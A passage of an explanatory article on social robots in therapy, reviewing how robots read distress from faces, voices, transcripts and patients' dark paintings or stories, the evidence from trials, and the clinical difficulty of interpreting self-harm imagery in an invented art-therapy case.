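# Social robots in therapy: misreading patients' distress and responding to emotionally loaded content

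## What social robots do in therapy and where a misreading can occur

Social robots are physical machines that interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or touch. Hospitals, care homes and research groups have tried them with people who have dementia, autism or anxiety, and with children undergoing needle procedures. More recently, they have been used in well-being coaching, art-making and exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. People sometimes show or tell the robot painful things. The robot's software then has to distinguish distress, meaning emotional suffering that a clinician would want to know about, from other emotionally loaded content, and the robot has to respond.

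In an invented case, a sixteen-year-old comes to an outpatient clinic for art therapy, in which a patient makes art and explores its meaning with a trained therapist. The therapist has left the first half of the session to a small humanoid robot with a camera, a microphone and software that can describe pictures and hold a conversation. The teenager paints a grey figure, adds red lines to its arms, puts the brush down and looks up, and the robot must say something.

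Therapists would call this self-harm imagery because it suggests self-injury, regardless of how the teenager is doing now. The teenager may be in danger this week, but the figure could equally come from a bad winter two years ago or a graphic novel, or represent a friend. A cheerful remark about the colors would be a serious mistake if the teenager is in danger, and an alarmed one could end a useful conversation if not.

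Few robots have taken part in art therapy so far. *Human-Robot Co-Creativity* (Bossema, Ben Allouch and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 articles on robots that create things with people and places four of them under art therapy. Three of the four cover a painting robot from Halmstad University in Sweden, used with adults, and the other covers drawing with disabled children. The review also mentions the "third hand", a metaphor for the way an art therapist supports a patient's creative work without imposing ideas on it, which a robot would fail to do if it told the patient what a picture means.

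### Kinds of robot and kinds of work

Unlike a chatbot or an on-screen character, a social robot is physically present. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a systematic review, makes physical presence a condition for including a study. *Potential Applications of Social Robots in Robot-Assisted Interventions for Social Anxiety* (Rasouli, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists gaze, facial expression, hand gestures, head orientation, distance-keeping and speech among the ways these robots engage people. Social robots vary widely, and many have only some of these abilities.

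*Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now* (Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx, 2019) describes the use of PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and does not speak, to keep people with dementia company. NAO, a knee-high humanoid, distracted children during vaccination in a Canadian trial summarized in *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019). In the study planned in *Evaluating a Social Robot Reception Service in an Italian Geriatric Hospital*, Pepper, a larger humanoid, is to receive patients together with NAO. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have used QTrobot, which has an animated face on a screen, as a well-being coach for employees.

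The people in charge of the robot have different responsibilities to its user in each of these jobs. In therapy, a clinician is responsible for the treatment of a condition or a serious difficulty. Coaching offers skills and encouragement to people who may have no diagnosis. Assessment collects information, for example by asking a child questions, so that a clinician can judge how the child is doing. A robot that overlooks distress during an assessment has failed at its task. A coaching robot may not have been designed to look for distress, although people in serious trouble sign up for coaching too. Cognitive behavioral exercises that a robot guides at home fall somewhere between therapy and coaching, since they use the content of a treatment without a therapist present.

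### Degrees of autonomy

Sometimes a human, rather than the robot, notices signs of distress. In a "Wizard of Oz" setup, an operator, often hidden from the patient, controls some or all of what the robot perceives, says and does. In the painting case, the operator would see the grey figure through the robot's camera and type the reply. Under supervised autonomy, the robot acts by itself while a therapist watches and can overrule it. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) credits this approach to Esteban and colleagues, who have therapists, psychologists or teachers set goals that the robot then pursues by itself. For example, the therapist might tell it to keep the teenager talking about the picture without offering an interpretation. A fully autonomous robot runs the session with no human help.

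*Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a systematic review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, covered 70 studies published between January 2019 and July 2023. It classed 68.6% of the robots as fully autonomous, 17.1% as semi-autonomous and 14.3% as non-autonomous. The first figure is easy to overinterpret because the search terms required a mention of machine learning or artificial intelligence, which favored robots with some autonomy, and the review counted a robot that played a fixed script without human help as fully autonomous. The sample also includes robot waiters, receptionists and shopping carts, and only 44.3% of the studies concerned health. None of the robots independently held the kind of open-ended conversation that large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text, now make possible.

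Robots in therapy have relied more on human operators. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) described remote control as typical of the field and full autonomy as "currently unrealistic and not desired", because in some therapeutic situations every action has to suit the patient's state. Seven years later, *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* still reported remote control in most robot therapies for the mental health of neurodivergent children, even though it takes up staff time. Studies with language models have started to give robots more autonomy. For *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (2026), Kian, Zong and colleagues left robots in students' homes for 15 days with an LLM supplying the dialogue. As of 2026, operators therefore remain common in studies with clinical groups,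 while the more autonomous robots are mostly tested with students and other volunteers.

Robots sold to care homes do not come with a hidden operator. PARO responds to touch by itself, and NAO and Pepper run whatever program someone has loaded. In the better-studied uses, a member of staff is also present. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, find the most consistent signs of benefit where trained staff ran PARO sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week, and they regard care robots as "facilitator-supported adjuncts" to human care.

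How to interpret a study's results depends on whether the robot or a human operator chose the responses. If a hidden operator hears a child mention a death in the family and picks a gentle reply, a report that the child responded well to the robot is evidence about the operator's judgment, delivered in a robot's voice. Robinson and colleagues deliberately accepted operator-controlled trials because they cared more about the outcomes of robot-delivered help than about the robot's ability to deliver it alone. Those trials are much weaker evidence about whether robots misread patients.

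### The steps of a session

In a paper in the workshop proceedings, Shukla, Oliver and Puig described a session for people with intellectual disability as a loop. A caregiver chooses an activity. Sensors record heart rate, skin conductance and video, and software uses features of these signals to estimate the person's emotional state and level of engagement. The robot then continues the activity, encourages the person or stops, in agreement with the caregiver. A session with a painting follows much the same order of sensing, interpretation, choice of response and, where necessary, hand-over, in which the robot passes a decision or a conversation to a human clinician.

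Sensing can fail for ordinary reasons. Glare on wet paint may hide the red lines from the camera, or the microphone may miss a sentence that the teenager mumbles. In 43.4% of the studies in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* whose robots spoke or made sounds, the robots did not use hearing, which the review attributes largely to the limits of speech recognition. Kian, Zong and colleagues tested seven open-source speech recognition packages and found that all performed poorly across their students' accents, so they had participants type their answers. This solved the accent problem but left the robot without the participants' tone of voice.

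Even when the image is clear and the transcript is correct, the software can misinterpret them. It may treat the red lines as decoration, or the grey paint as a sign of depression when the teenager had run out of blue.

The robot can respond badly even when it reads the patient correctly, for instance by asking a string of blunt questions after its software detects possible self-harm. Handing over to a therapist can also fail, mostly for organizational reasons. An alert may appear on a screen nobody is watching, or the therapist may have stopped opening alerts after too many false alarms.

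A robot can misread a patient's state in two ways. In a miss, it treats real distress as harmless, and in a false alarm, it treats harmless content as a sign of danger. Which error occurs, if any, depends on the teenager's actual condition, however dark the painting looks, so the same reply to the same picture can be a miss one week and correct the next. A clumsy reply after a correct reading is neither, though it may hurt just as much. If the robot sends an alert that no one receives, the patient is no better off than after a miss.

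### The trial evidence

Clinical trials of social robots have mostly measured whether people feel or function better afterwards, which gives little information about how often the robot misread them. Robinson and colleagues, who searched in November 2018, found 27 randomized trials with a median of 34 participants. Six of these trials followed people up, for 2 to 12 weeks. Kim and Jeon, who searched up to April 2026 using somewhat different criteria, found 34 trials with 2,476 participants in total and a median of 62. Nineteen of the 34 lasted ten weeks or longer, and nine were a single session. Trials have grown but are still small, and Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 as having a low overall risk of bias. Part of that risk is unavoidable because participants can see whether a robot is in the room.

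The benefits look modest. Of the seven outcomes that Kim and Jeon pooled, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and anxiety in people with dementia, improved by a statistically significant margin (standardized difference 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). That result was no longer significant in five of the six re-analyses that each left out one trial. A large, well-proven benefit might justify tolerating occasional errors, but there is not yet good evidence that social robots provide one.

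The patients in these trials also weren't much like the teenager in the example. Fourteen trials enrolled older adults with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, nine enrolled autistic children aged 3 to 12, four enrolled children in hospital, and seven enrolled other adults, such as people recovering from a stroke. All the trials appeared between 2015 and 2024, so the newest conversational robots are missing. *Social robots in adult psychiatry* (2025), a review from the Medical University of Graz, calls the use of these robots in psychiatry restricted and controversial. The studies it found concern schizophrenia, autism and intellectual disability, but not depression.

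Research on robots that use language models is newer and even more limited. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, tested their system with 103 people in one laboratory session each, and with four people over six weeks at home. In the 15-day study by Kian, Zong and colleagues, 38 students finished, 14 of them with a robot. The researchers excluded anyone who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on which such a score indicates moderately severe to severe depression. After consulting their university's ethics board, they had decided that an untested system would put severely depressed students at unnecessary risk. The decision seems right, but it means the study left out many of the people for whom missing signs of distress would be most dangerous.

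Reporting of harm is the weakest part of this literature. An adverse event is any unwanted medical or psychological occurrence during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Kim and Jeon list adverse events among the data they extracted from each trial, but their main text gives no count of them. *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults*, a 2026 scoping review of a neighboring field that includes exoskeletons, found that safety was insufficiently reported and warned against taking this gap as evidence that no adverse events occurred. Likewise, if the published trials of social robots report no emotional harm, that does not show that the robots upset nobody.

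Robot studies that record safety may look mainly for accidents. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, a 2026 study, covered collisions, falls or accidents, and feeling unsafe near the robot. It reported no adverse events caused by the robot, but none of its three safety items covered whether the robot made anyone sad. The Italian plan for a robot reception service, however, lists distress as a possible effect of meeting two humanoid robots. Under that plan, a researcher stays in the area and the session ends if a patient no longer wants to interact.

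Some trials do measure feelings, and the results are not always favorable. Robinson and colleagues record a trial with 36 autistic children in which the robot group showed more negative emotion than children who did tabletop activities. Kim and Jeon cite another in which children's positive mood fell further after a stressful task with a robot present than in the comparison group. These results are group averages, so they don't show whether any one child was left worse off by something the robot said.

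Studies without robots have the same gap in assessing adverse events, which suggests that it will not close by itself as robots come to rely on the language models used in chatbots. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, a review of self-guided digital programs for young people, found that 12 of 37 studies described how they assessed adverse events. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that only two studies of text chatbots built on generative AI had formal monitoring, and none defined an adverse event. A trial of the painting robot would need to define adverse events before the first session, including false alarms that frighten a patient and warning signs that reach the therapist too late.

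## How a robot infers distress from faces, voices and words

The signals a robot receives, and may misread, depend largely on how much patients choose to show and tell it. Two small studies suggest that people open up more to a robot over several weeks.

Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, analyzed what 26 university students typed during daily exercises at home over 15 days. Fourteen used Blossom, a crochet-covered robot that read a language model's messages aloud, and twelve used a chatbot. Annotators marked each reply as high or low in "evaluative intimacy", the disclosure of opinions, judgments and emotions rather than facts. The average share of high-intimacy replies rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last with the robot but fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot, and the difference between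 the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The comparison uses only two days per student. Even the annotators, who had the full text and two weeks of training, agreed on only about 80% of replies.

The second study, *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), had no comparison group. Over five weeks, 34 people caring unpaid for a relative or friend talked with Pepper ten times by video call. A hidden experimenter triggered Pepper's scripted questions about everyday topics, including money, relationships and mental health. Answers grew by about 2.8 seconds and 6.6 words with each session, which implies an increase from roughly 50 words to 110 over the ten sessions. Longer answers are not necessarily more intimate, and practice alone might explain some of the growth. Laban and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment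 of theirs in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot.

If these trends hold, a robot that patients like will have more chances to misread them than one they ignore. If its software misreads one statement in twenty, it will make two errors on average in a session where the patient makes 40 statements, and four where the patient makes 80. The additional statements may also be more painful, and misreading those does more damage. Longer answers give the software more context, which could lower the error rate per statement, but neither study measured that rate.

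### Faces

*Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (Axelsson, Churamani and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-being coach, built at the University of Cambridge, that responded to participants' facial expressions. The camera in the forehead of the robot, a Pepper, took 30 pictures a second. A program found and cropped the participant's face in each picture. A neural network then rated the expression's valence (how negative or positive it looked) and arousal (how intense it was), each on a scale from −1 to 1.

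The system averaged these numbers over the last five seconds of an answer, or about 150 pictures. The result fell into one of five categories: four combinations of positive or negative valence with positive or negative arousal, and a neutral category for valence between −0.10 and 0.10. The category determined which scripted reply Pepper gave. Apart from yes and no, the participants' words did not affect the robot's choices, so someone who described a bereavement with a polite smile could have received a reply written for good news.

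Twenty students and university members tried three versions of this coach in random order, one in each of three rounds. One version followed a fixed script and ignored the face, one used the network as described, and one used a network that adapted to the individual's expressions. In the first round, participants rated both face-reading versions higher than the fixed script for understanding how they felt. In the second round, they rated the fixed script higher than both. With 20 people split three ways in each round, either result could be due to chance. Still, people sometimes felt better understood by the version that ignored their faces, so a patient's sense of being understood is a poor test of whether the software read the face correctly.

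Software can misread the expression itself for superficial reasons. Gratch reports in *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* that many programs lose track of a face that turns more than ten or twenty degrees away from the camera. A change in lighting can also alter the result. One program mistook the gap between a woman's fingers for a mouth, and another ignored a person who was looking down and picked out a picture of Abraham Lincoln in the background. In a single video frame, a mouth saying "cheese" looks the same as a smile.

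Most of these problems can occur together in a painting session. The teenager with the grey figure looks down at the paper, talks while painting, rubs her chin and sits in a room with other patients' portraits on the wall. Engineers have partial remedies, such as training on three-dimensional head models and filtering out the movements of speech. Some errors are also more common for particular groups. For example, a system that Gratch helped develop misclassified Black workers as disengaged from a task more often than white workers.

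Even a correct reading of an expression doesn't establish what the person feels. The networks learn from pictures of actors or pictures labeled by human coders, so at best they reproduce the judgment of an onlooker who knows nothing about the situation. Gratch, citing a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues among other work, describes an emerging consensus that expressions and feelings are only loosely connected. People adjust their expressions to the company and to social norms, and they use them deliberately, much as they use words. The main finding of a 2021 study by Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues is its title: *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*.

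According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, a 2026 review, jealousy, envy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression, and shame shows in the body rather than the face. Regret and shame come up often in therapy. A program that crops the picture to the face, as the Cambridge coach did, loses the posture that might have revealed shame.

There is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers people's reactions to 2,185 emotionally evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The facial movements that a video provoked predicted very accurately what its viewers felt on average, but the study also found high variability between individuals. A therapy robot has one patient in front of it and usually no comparable group to average over.

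Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, attribute part of the confusion to researchers conflating three questions: which faces people make when they feel something, how accurately others infer the feeling, and how others respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. High scores on posed faces may therefore be of very little use to a clinic, since the people pictured may not have felt anything.

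Facial analysis has worked better when the setting stayed the same. Gratch notes that algorithms have detected risk of depression or suicide from expressions in clinical interviews, and attributes this to their being trained and used in similar situations. By that reasoning, a program trained on structured interviews might work in other structured interviews but fail in art therapy. A general-purpose face reader gives a robot enough evidence to ask the patient a question, but not enough to draw a conclusion.

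### Voices

Tone of voice can add information that a transcript leaves out. A network trained on large amounts of speech converts the sound into numerical features, and a second stage turns these into an emotion label or into scores for dimensions such as valence and arousal. According to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), developers have built and tested most such systems on controlled recordings, often of actors in quiet rooms. Spontaneous speech, background noise and a wide range of speakers make the task much harder.

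A 2025 competition at Interspeech, a speech technology conference, tested how well systems recognize emotion in natural speech from podcasts. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) lists the eight labels used in the data as anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. The winning system, described in *MEDUSA* (2025), chose the right label for 43% of the test clips, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

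Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on rare emotions. One system in *Lessons Learnt* labeled 60.5% of clips correctly on a different test set, but its macro-F1 score was 0.355. This score runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both misses and false alarms, and weights every emotion equally, however rare. A large gap between the two figures means the system did well on common emotions and badly on some of the rare ones, and rare cases matter most in therapy.

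Combining voice with words helps somewhat. *MEDUSA* pools 14 models, 12 of which use both sound and text. In the developers' internal tests, the two models that used only sound had macro-F1 scores of 0.394 and 0.403. The 12 that also used text scored from 0.368 to 0.440, and all 14 together scored 0.472. Adding a second channel therefore does not guarantee a better reading, and the pooled system still made many mistakes.

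None of the eight labels means clinical distress. A system might label a patient who describes hopelessness in a level voice as neutral, and one who laughs nervously while talking about an assault as happy. Podcast speakers also know they have an audience, whereas patients may be struggling to speak at all, so the competition's figures are only a rough guide to performance in a clinic.

Newer robots can pass speech directly to a single model that handles both sound and language, which in principle preserves the speaker's tone. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025) tested such a robot in 11 sessions. On average, participants rated the robot's active listening and their comfort in sharing emotions above the neutral midpoint. These ratings of the experience are encouraging, but they do not measure whether the model detected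 cues such as a tremor in someone's voice.

### Transcripts and pauses

Many robots still convert speech into text before a language model processes it, and the conversion can change the meaning. In *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020) used a commercial Google service to transcribe recordings of 100 therapy sessions, each with a different patient, and compared the output with human transcripts. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, averaged 25% and ranged from 8% to 74% between sessions.

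Clinicians marked 97 sentences about harm to oneself or others in 20 of the sessions. The average speech recognition error rate for these sentences was 34%, but the difference from the overall rate could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The median was only 16%, so most were transcribed fairly well, while a minority were badly garbled, some of them completely. By one measure, speech recognition changed the meaning of these sentences less than that of the rest. The concern is therefore the small number of badly garbled sentences, since the results don't establish that speech recognition fails especially often on talk of self-harm.

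Speech recognition software can change the meaning of a sentence by getting one word wrong. In one transcript, it changed a therapist's question about plans to "hurt yourself" to one about plans to "dirt yourself". It also transcribed a patient's report of still feeling "depressed" as still feeling "the preston". Both errors could contribute to missed distress. In another case, the software changed someone's intention to "appeal the schools" to an intention to "kill the schools", which could cause a false alarm.

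Miner and colleagues also counted how often the service correctly transcribed particular words. Patients said "dead", "death", "depression", "died" or "suicide" 103 times, and the service transcribed 86 of these correctly. It also produced one of the words 18 times when the patient had said something else. Its sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) and positive predictive value (the share of detections that are correct) were therefore both 83%. These figures measure only whether the words were recognised, and a correctly transcribed "died" may refer to a grandmother, a character in a film or a phone battery.

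Speech recognition has improved since then. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, a 2026 proof-of-concept study, reports an average word error rate of 9.4% across six interviews with patients whose diagnoses included depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The two studies used different recordings, so the drop from 25% is only a rough measure of progress. Patients in the older study spoke about 3,700 words per session on average, and the newer rate would still produce about 350 errors in that many words. Some errors in the 2026 study mattered clinically. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backward as a test of concentration, but the transcript contained only three of the five letters, so anyone who relied on it might have concluded that he could not concentrate.

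Silence causes a different kind of error, because a robot has to decide when the patient has finished speaking. A simple method is to wait for a pause of a certain length. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a baseline system with one based on models of human turn-taking. The researchers warned users of the baseline that longer pauses could lead the robot to interrupt them, while users of the other system could talk as they would to a person. Everyone wore a headset, and each conversation lasted seven minutes.

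People often pause before the hardest part of a sentence. If the teenager says "It's about my brother" and stops to collect herself, a robot that takes the silence for the end of her turn passes only that harmless-sounding fragment to its language model and may reply with a cheerful question about brothers. She may then decide not to finish. Making the robot wait longer reduces these interruptions but slows its replies to ordinary remarks. Tests with a headset and a volunteer who has no trouble speaking make the problem look easier than it would be in a therapy room.

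Robots are also getting better at handling interruptions from patients. The system in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) sorts interruptions into agreement, help, requests for clarification and attempts to take over the conversation, and responds differently to each. In tests with 21 people, it handled 104 of 111 interruptions successfully. But the tasks were a timed decision and a contentious discussion, and neither involved anyone trying to talk about something painful.

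A robot can detect a remark without difficulty and still mistake its purpose. One participant in the study by Axelsson and colleagues asked the coach to repeat a question and thought that it had recorded the request as the answer. This error would matter more in an assessment than in a gratitude exercise, because it could leave the clinician with an answer that the patient never gave.

### Words

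A language model receives the transcript, along with the developers' instructions and usually the earlier conversation. It generates a likely continuation piece by piece, which becomes the robot's reply. The Cambridge coach produced a valence score that someone could inspect afterwards, but a language model that replies directly leaves no separate record of how it interpreted the patient unless the developers ask for one.

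Every earlier error also reaches the model. Given "still been feeling the preston", a capable model may guess the intended word from the context, but it may equally treat "preston" as a name and respond with a question about that person.

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes three emotions that such software might infer: the one a speaker feels, the one the speaker is trying to convey, and the one a listener perceives. These often coincide, but a patient who wants to reassure the robot may feel despair, try to convey calm and come across as tired. Many systems instead measure how emotional the language is, whatever their developers say they are for.

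Judging distress by emotionally loaded words can miss real distress or find it where there is none. A patient who mentions that she won't need her bus pass next month uses no emotional words. She may have bought a bicycle, or she may not expect to be alive. Another patient says his homework is killing him and means only that he has a lot of it. A modern language model will usually recognize that figure of speech. The bus pass remark is harder to interpret because the words don't show which explanation is true, and even a good therapist would have to ask.

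Mohammad holds that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, but can detect some aspect of it in some contexts well enough to be useful. Mohammad compares this to machine translation, which produces helpful results, and some harmful ones, even though it does not fully capture what the writer meant. This position seems reasonable for therapy too, provided that the robot's output is treated as a guess. Patients do not always know what they feel, so their own answers can also be wrong, though they are usually the best evidence available.

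### What a single label leaves out

Even a correct label for a patient's emotion can mislead. In *Design for an Art Therapy Robot*, Cooney and Menezes (2018) describe four properties of emotion that matter for the painting robot they were developing at Halmstad University. Emotions often occur in mixtures, are usually about someone or something, change over time, and are expressed through ambiguous signals.

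Cooney and Menezes describe a hypothetical case in which a robot infers that a person who has watched a horror film is afraid of a caregiver. If the caregiver walks in during the last scene, the software could correctly detect fear but misidentify what the person is afraid of. If the robot reports its inference, the care home may investigate a blameless employee. Cooney and Menezes also worry that caregivers who learn of a patient's hostile feelings toward them may treat the patient worse.

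The same case illustrates the other properties. The viewer may be enjoying the film while feeling afraid, so "afraid" describes only part of the emotion. Ten minutes later the fear may have gone, although it is still in the robot's record. And the wide eyes that the camera detected might have been a sign of surprise, not fear.

Emotional signals in therapy are often ambiguous. A parent may be both happy and sad when a child leaves home. Someone who has been miserable all day can smile just as the robot takes its measurement. A nod may express agreement, thanks or mere acknowledgment, and sometimes irony. An angry patient might be angry with the robot, with a sister or with the situation in general, and a reply that helps in one case would be out of place in the others.

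Many systems represent emotion as numbers, which makes such losses hard to avoid. The Cambridge coach averaged valence over five seconds, so a participant who laughed and then welled up could have ended with a valence near zero, which the program treated as neutral. The Halmstad prototype inferred valence and arousal from brain waves recorded through a headset, sorted each into six levels and chose a style of painting to match. These two numbers don't record what the emotion is about. Cooney and Menezes acknowledge this gap and recommend that a robot always ask the person for confirmation.

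Language models partly remove this limitation because they can write that a patient seems proud of her son and sad that he is leaving. That detail is lost if the next program accepts only a yes or a no, as an alarm does. A therapist who receives the full sentence can judge whether it fits what she knows about the family, but if she receives only an alert, she has to assess the patient's feelings from scratch.

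### Differences between patients

Average error rates are a poor guide to how well a robot reads patients who express themselves unusually, and separate figures for these patients are scarce. *Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services*, a 2023 pilot study, notes that few researchers had compared word error rates between diagnostic groups in mental health settings. Researchers expect facial analysis to have problems with autism, dementia and flat affect, but they infer this mostly from how the software works, and there is little direct measurement.

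Autistic patients may show strong feelings in ways that are missing from the robot's training pictures. Cooney and Menezes caution that reading emotion from faces and speech might not work for people who have autism or paralysis or have had a stroke. They suggest brain-wave headsets and thermal cameras as alternatives, though these are demanding for a distressed child. Mohammad warns that a system that recognizes only some ways of expressing emotion implicitly treats the others as abnormal. A robot using such a system might respond warmly to an autistic teenager only when the teenager imitates other people's expressions.

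Flat affect, a marked reduction in outward expression, can accompany depression and schizophrenia. A system like the Cambridge coach could therefore classify a very distressed patient as neutral because their face hardly moves. Gratch points out that many programs count the movements of speech as expression, so a study may seem to show flattened expressions in depressed people merely because they spoke less. For the same reason, a system could make the opposite error and mistake a quiet but contented patient for a depressed one.

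The speech figures above may not hold for young children. Miner and colleagues studied patients aged 18 to 52, with an average age of 23, and warned that their results might not apply to other groups. A five-year-old who mispronounces words, changes the subject mid-sentence and mixes real events with make-believe speaks very differently from a college counseling client. A developer would need to measure the error rate with children of that age before relying on the transcript.

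Culture affects how much emotion shows on the face. The experiment with 2,185 videos found that facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures it covered, but that many expressions in Japan were more nuanced than in North America and Europe. If developers set the threshold for sadness using American faces, a robot could miss the same sadness in a Japanese patient. Lowering the threshold for everyone would produce more false alarms elsewhere. Adapting to each patient, as one version of the Cambridge coach did, is more promising, but the robot needs enough time with each person to learn their ordinary face.

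The most relevant recent evidence on dementia comes from people who might have to live or work with such a robot. For *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care*, Harmsen, Adam and colleagues (2026) held 13 focus groups and 20 interviews in the Netherlands with 32 healthcare professionals, 14 family caregivers, seven people with intellectual disabilities and four people with dementia. No one tried a robot, so the study shows what people want and fear, but not how often a robot would recognise distress correctly.

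Participants considered emotion recognition essential. They wanted the robot to detect distress early, comfort or distract the person, and alert staff when necessary. They also expected it to use cameras, along with wearable sensors that track signals such as heart rate. Professionals doubted that emotion recognition would work in advanced dementia, where rapid decline may make misinterpretation more likely and a wrong response could add to the person's distress. One professional who works with people with intellectual disabilities feared that a robot's approach might shock clients who needed human closeness at that moment.

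The residents' views differed between settings. Some people with intellectual disabilities liked the idea of a listener who would not judge them. People with dementia had mixed feelings, and one preferred a human visitor because a person can answer back. All four people with dementia could give consent and were living independently when the study began, so the researchers did not hear directly from anyone with advanced dementia.

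More cameras and sensors might reduce errors, but they also raise privacy concerns. One family caregiver saw the purpose of filming someone's raw emotion but still described it as very intrusive. Harmsen and colleagues conclude that emotion recognition should for now support caregivers' decisions, and that humans should continue to interpret complex emotions in dementia care.

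## How a robot interprets dark paintings and stories

Unlike a facial expression, a patient's painting or story may be about the past, another person or no real person, so software can describe it accurately and still misjudge the patient. Dark pictures are especially hard to interpret because many are not warnings, but a few are the only warning a patient gives.

Joan Phillips, an American art therapist, devotes a chapter of Malchiodi's *Handbook of Art Therapy* (2003) to violent imagery. She considers it more likely in adolescence than at any other age, and teenagers with and without serious problems produce it. She found little research on what it means, so her chapter relies mainly on the art therapy literature and her own practice. The chapter is mostly about violence toward others, but it also covers depression and suicide.

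### What the grey figure could mean

The teenager at the clinic may have painted red lines on the grey figure's arms because she is in danger now, and she may not say so. Phillips recalls a girl in a hospital art therapy group who drew a wounded head with a caption about hurting and nobody caring. The girl denied having suicidal thoughts, but staff searched her room because of the drawing and found hidden objects that she could have used to injure herself. A robot that relied on her answer would have missed this. A single case doesn't show how often such searches find nothing, but it is a good reason not to rely solely on a patient's calm denial.

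The painting does not show most of the facts that would confirm a present danger. When a teenager's art threatens other people, Phillips looks for a named target, access to weapons and a stated intention. For self-harm, the equivalents would be a plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts, none of which the painting shows.

The figure might also show the bad winter two years ago. The painting doesn't show when the scene takes place, so the robot would have to ask, or a therapist who knows the teenager's history would have to recognize it. If the danger is over, an alarm about immediate risk would be false. But the memory may still hurt, and a robot that dismissed the picture because it shows the past would miss her distress.

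It is also possible that painting the figure is helping her. Freud's term "sublimation" means releasing tension or an unacceptable impulse through a productive activity such as art. Phillips writes that ordinary adolescents often deal with anger successfully this way, although she sees risks in letting someone repeat violent images without reflection or direction. She contrasts sublimation, which is typically unconscious, with rehearsal, in which a person uses art to plan something with some awareness of doing so.

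Sublimation and a threat can look identical in a painting, and Phillips considers them difficult to tell apart even for an experienced therapist who has good rapport with the patient. It would help to know whether the teenager seems calmer or more agitated after painting, and whether her pictures change from week to week or repeat the same scene. Cooney and Menezes, who designed the Halmstad painting robot, list this resemblance among the reasons a robot might make a mistake. If the robot stopped the session for safety, it could interrupt the activity that was relieving her distress.

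According to Phillips, almost every adolescent therapy group goes through a stage of using profane and violent imagery to test how the therapist or the institution will react. The teenager looked up as soon as she put the brush down, which fits this explanation, but people look up from finished paintings for many reasons. A test is more plausible in an early session, or if she watches for a reaction and loses interest when there isn't one. With a robot as the therapist, she may just be curious about what it will do.

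Or she may have copied the figure from a graphic novel. Phillips mentions Stephen King's books and films such as *The Crow* and *The Matrix* as sources for teenagers of her time, and advises therapists to find out in conversation whether an image comes from popular media or the patient's own imagination. Invented images can be more worrying because they may be linked to delusional thinking, though Phillips does not assume they always indicate trouble. A language model might have the advantage of recognizing a character that a middle-aged therapist has never heard of.

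Finding the source does not rule out danger, however, because a teenager can choose a character because its story resembles her own. Phillips cites a study of male prisoners whose drawings of people looked like film criminals, which led the researchers to ask whether the men identified with those figures. The grey figure could be a quotation, a memory and a test of the robot all at once.

Stories are in some respects easier to interpret than paintings, because software can usually tell who gets hurt and how the story ends. But a first-person narrator may be invented, and a child's story about a lost rabbit may be about a dead father. A patient who ends a story with the hero's death may be expressing despair or may have run out of time to write. The robot would need to know whether anything similar happened, to whom, and what the patient thinks about the ending.

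Phillips concludes that the source of a violent image may matter more than its content, and that the key factor in assessing it is context: the patient's family, history, behavior and earlier pictures. A robot has the painting, the conversation and perhaps a file of previous work. Giving it the rest would raise privacy problems, and Cooney and Menezes recommend limiting what a robot knows about a patient, for example by withholding the list of medications. That restriction is sensible, but it leaves the robot with less information than the therapist has. The robot is therefore better suited to collecting some of the missing facts than to deciding which explanation of the image is right.

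### Whether drawings can diagnose anything

Psychologists have long tried to reduce this ambiguity by giving everyone the same drawing task and looking for features that distinguish people with mental disorders. These projective tests assume that people project their feelings onto a loosely defined task. In the house-tree-person test, introduced in 1948, someone draws a house, a tree and a person, and an examiner scores features such as size, shading and missing parts. If dark drawings reliably indicated a disorder, a robot could use the same signs.

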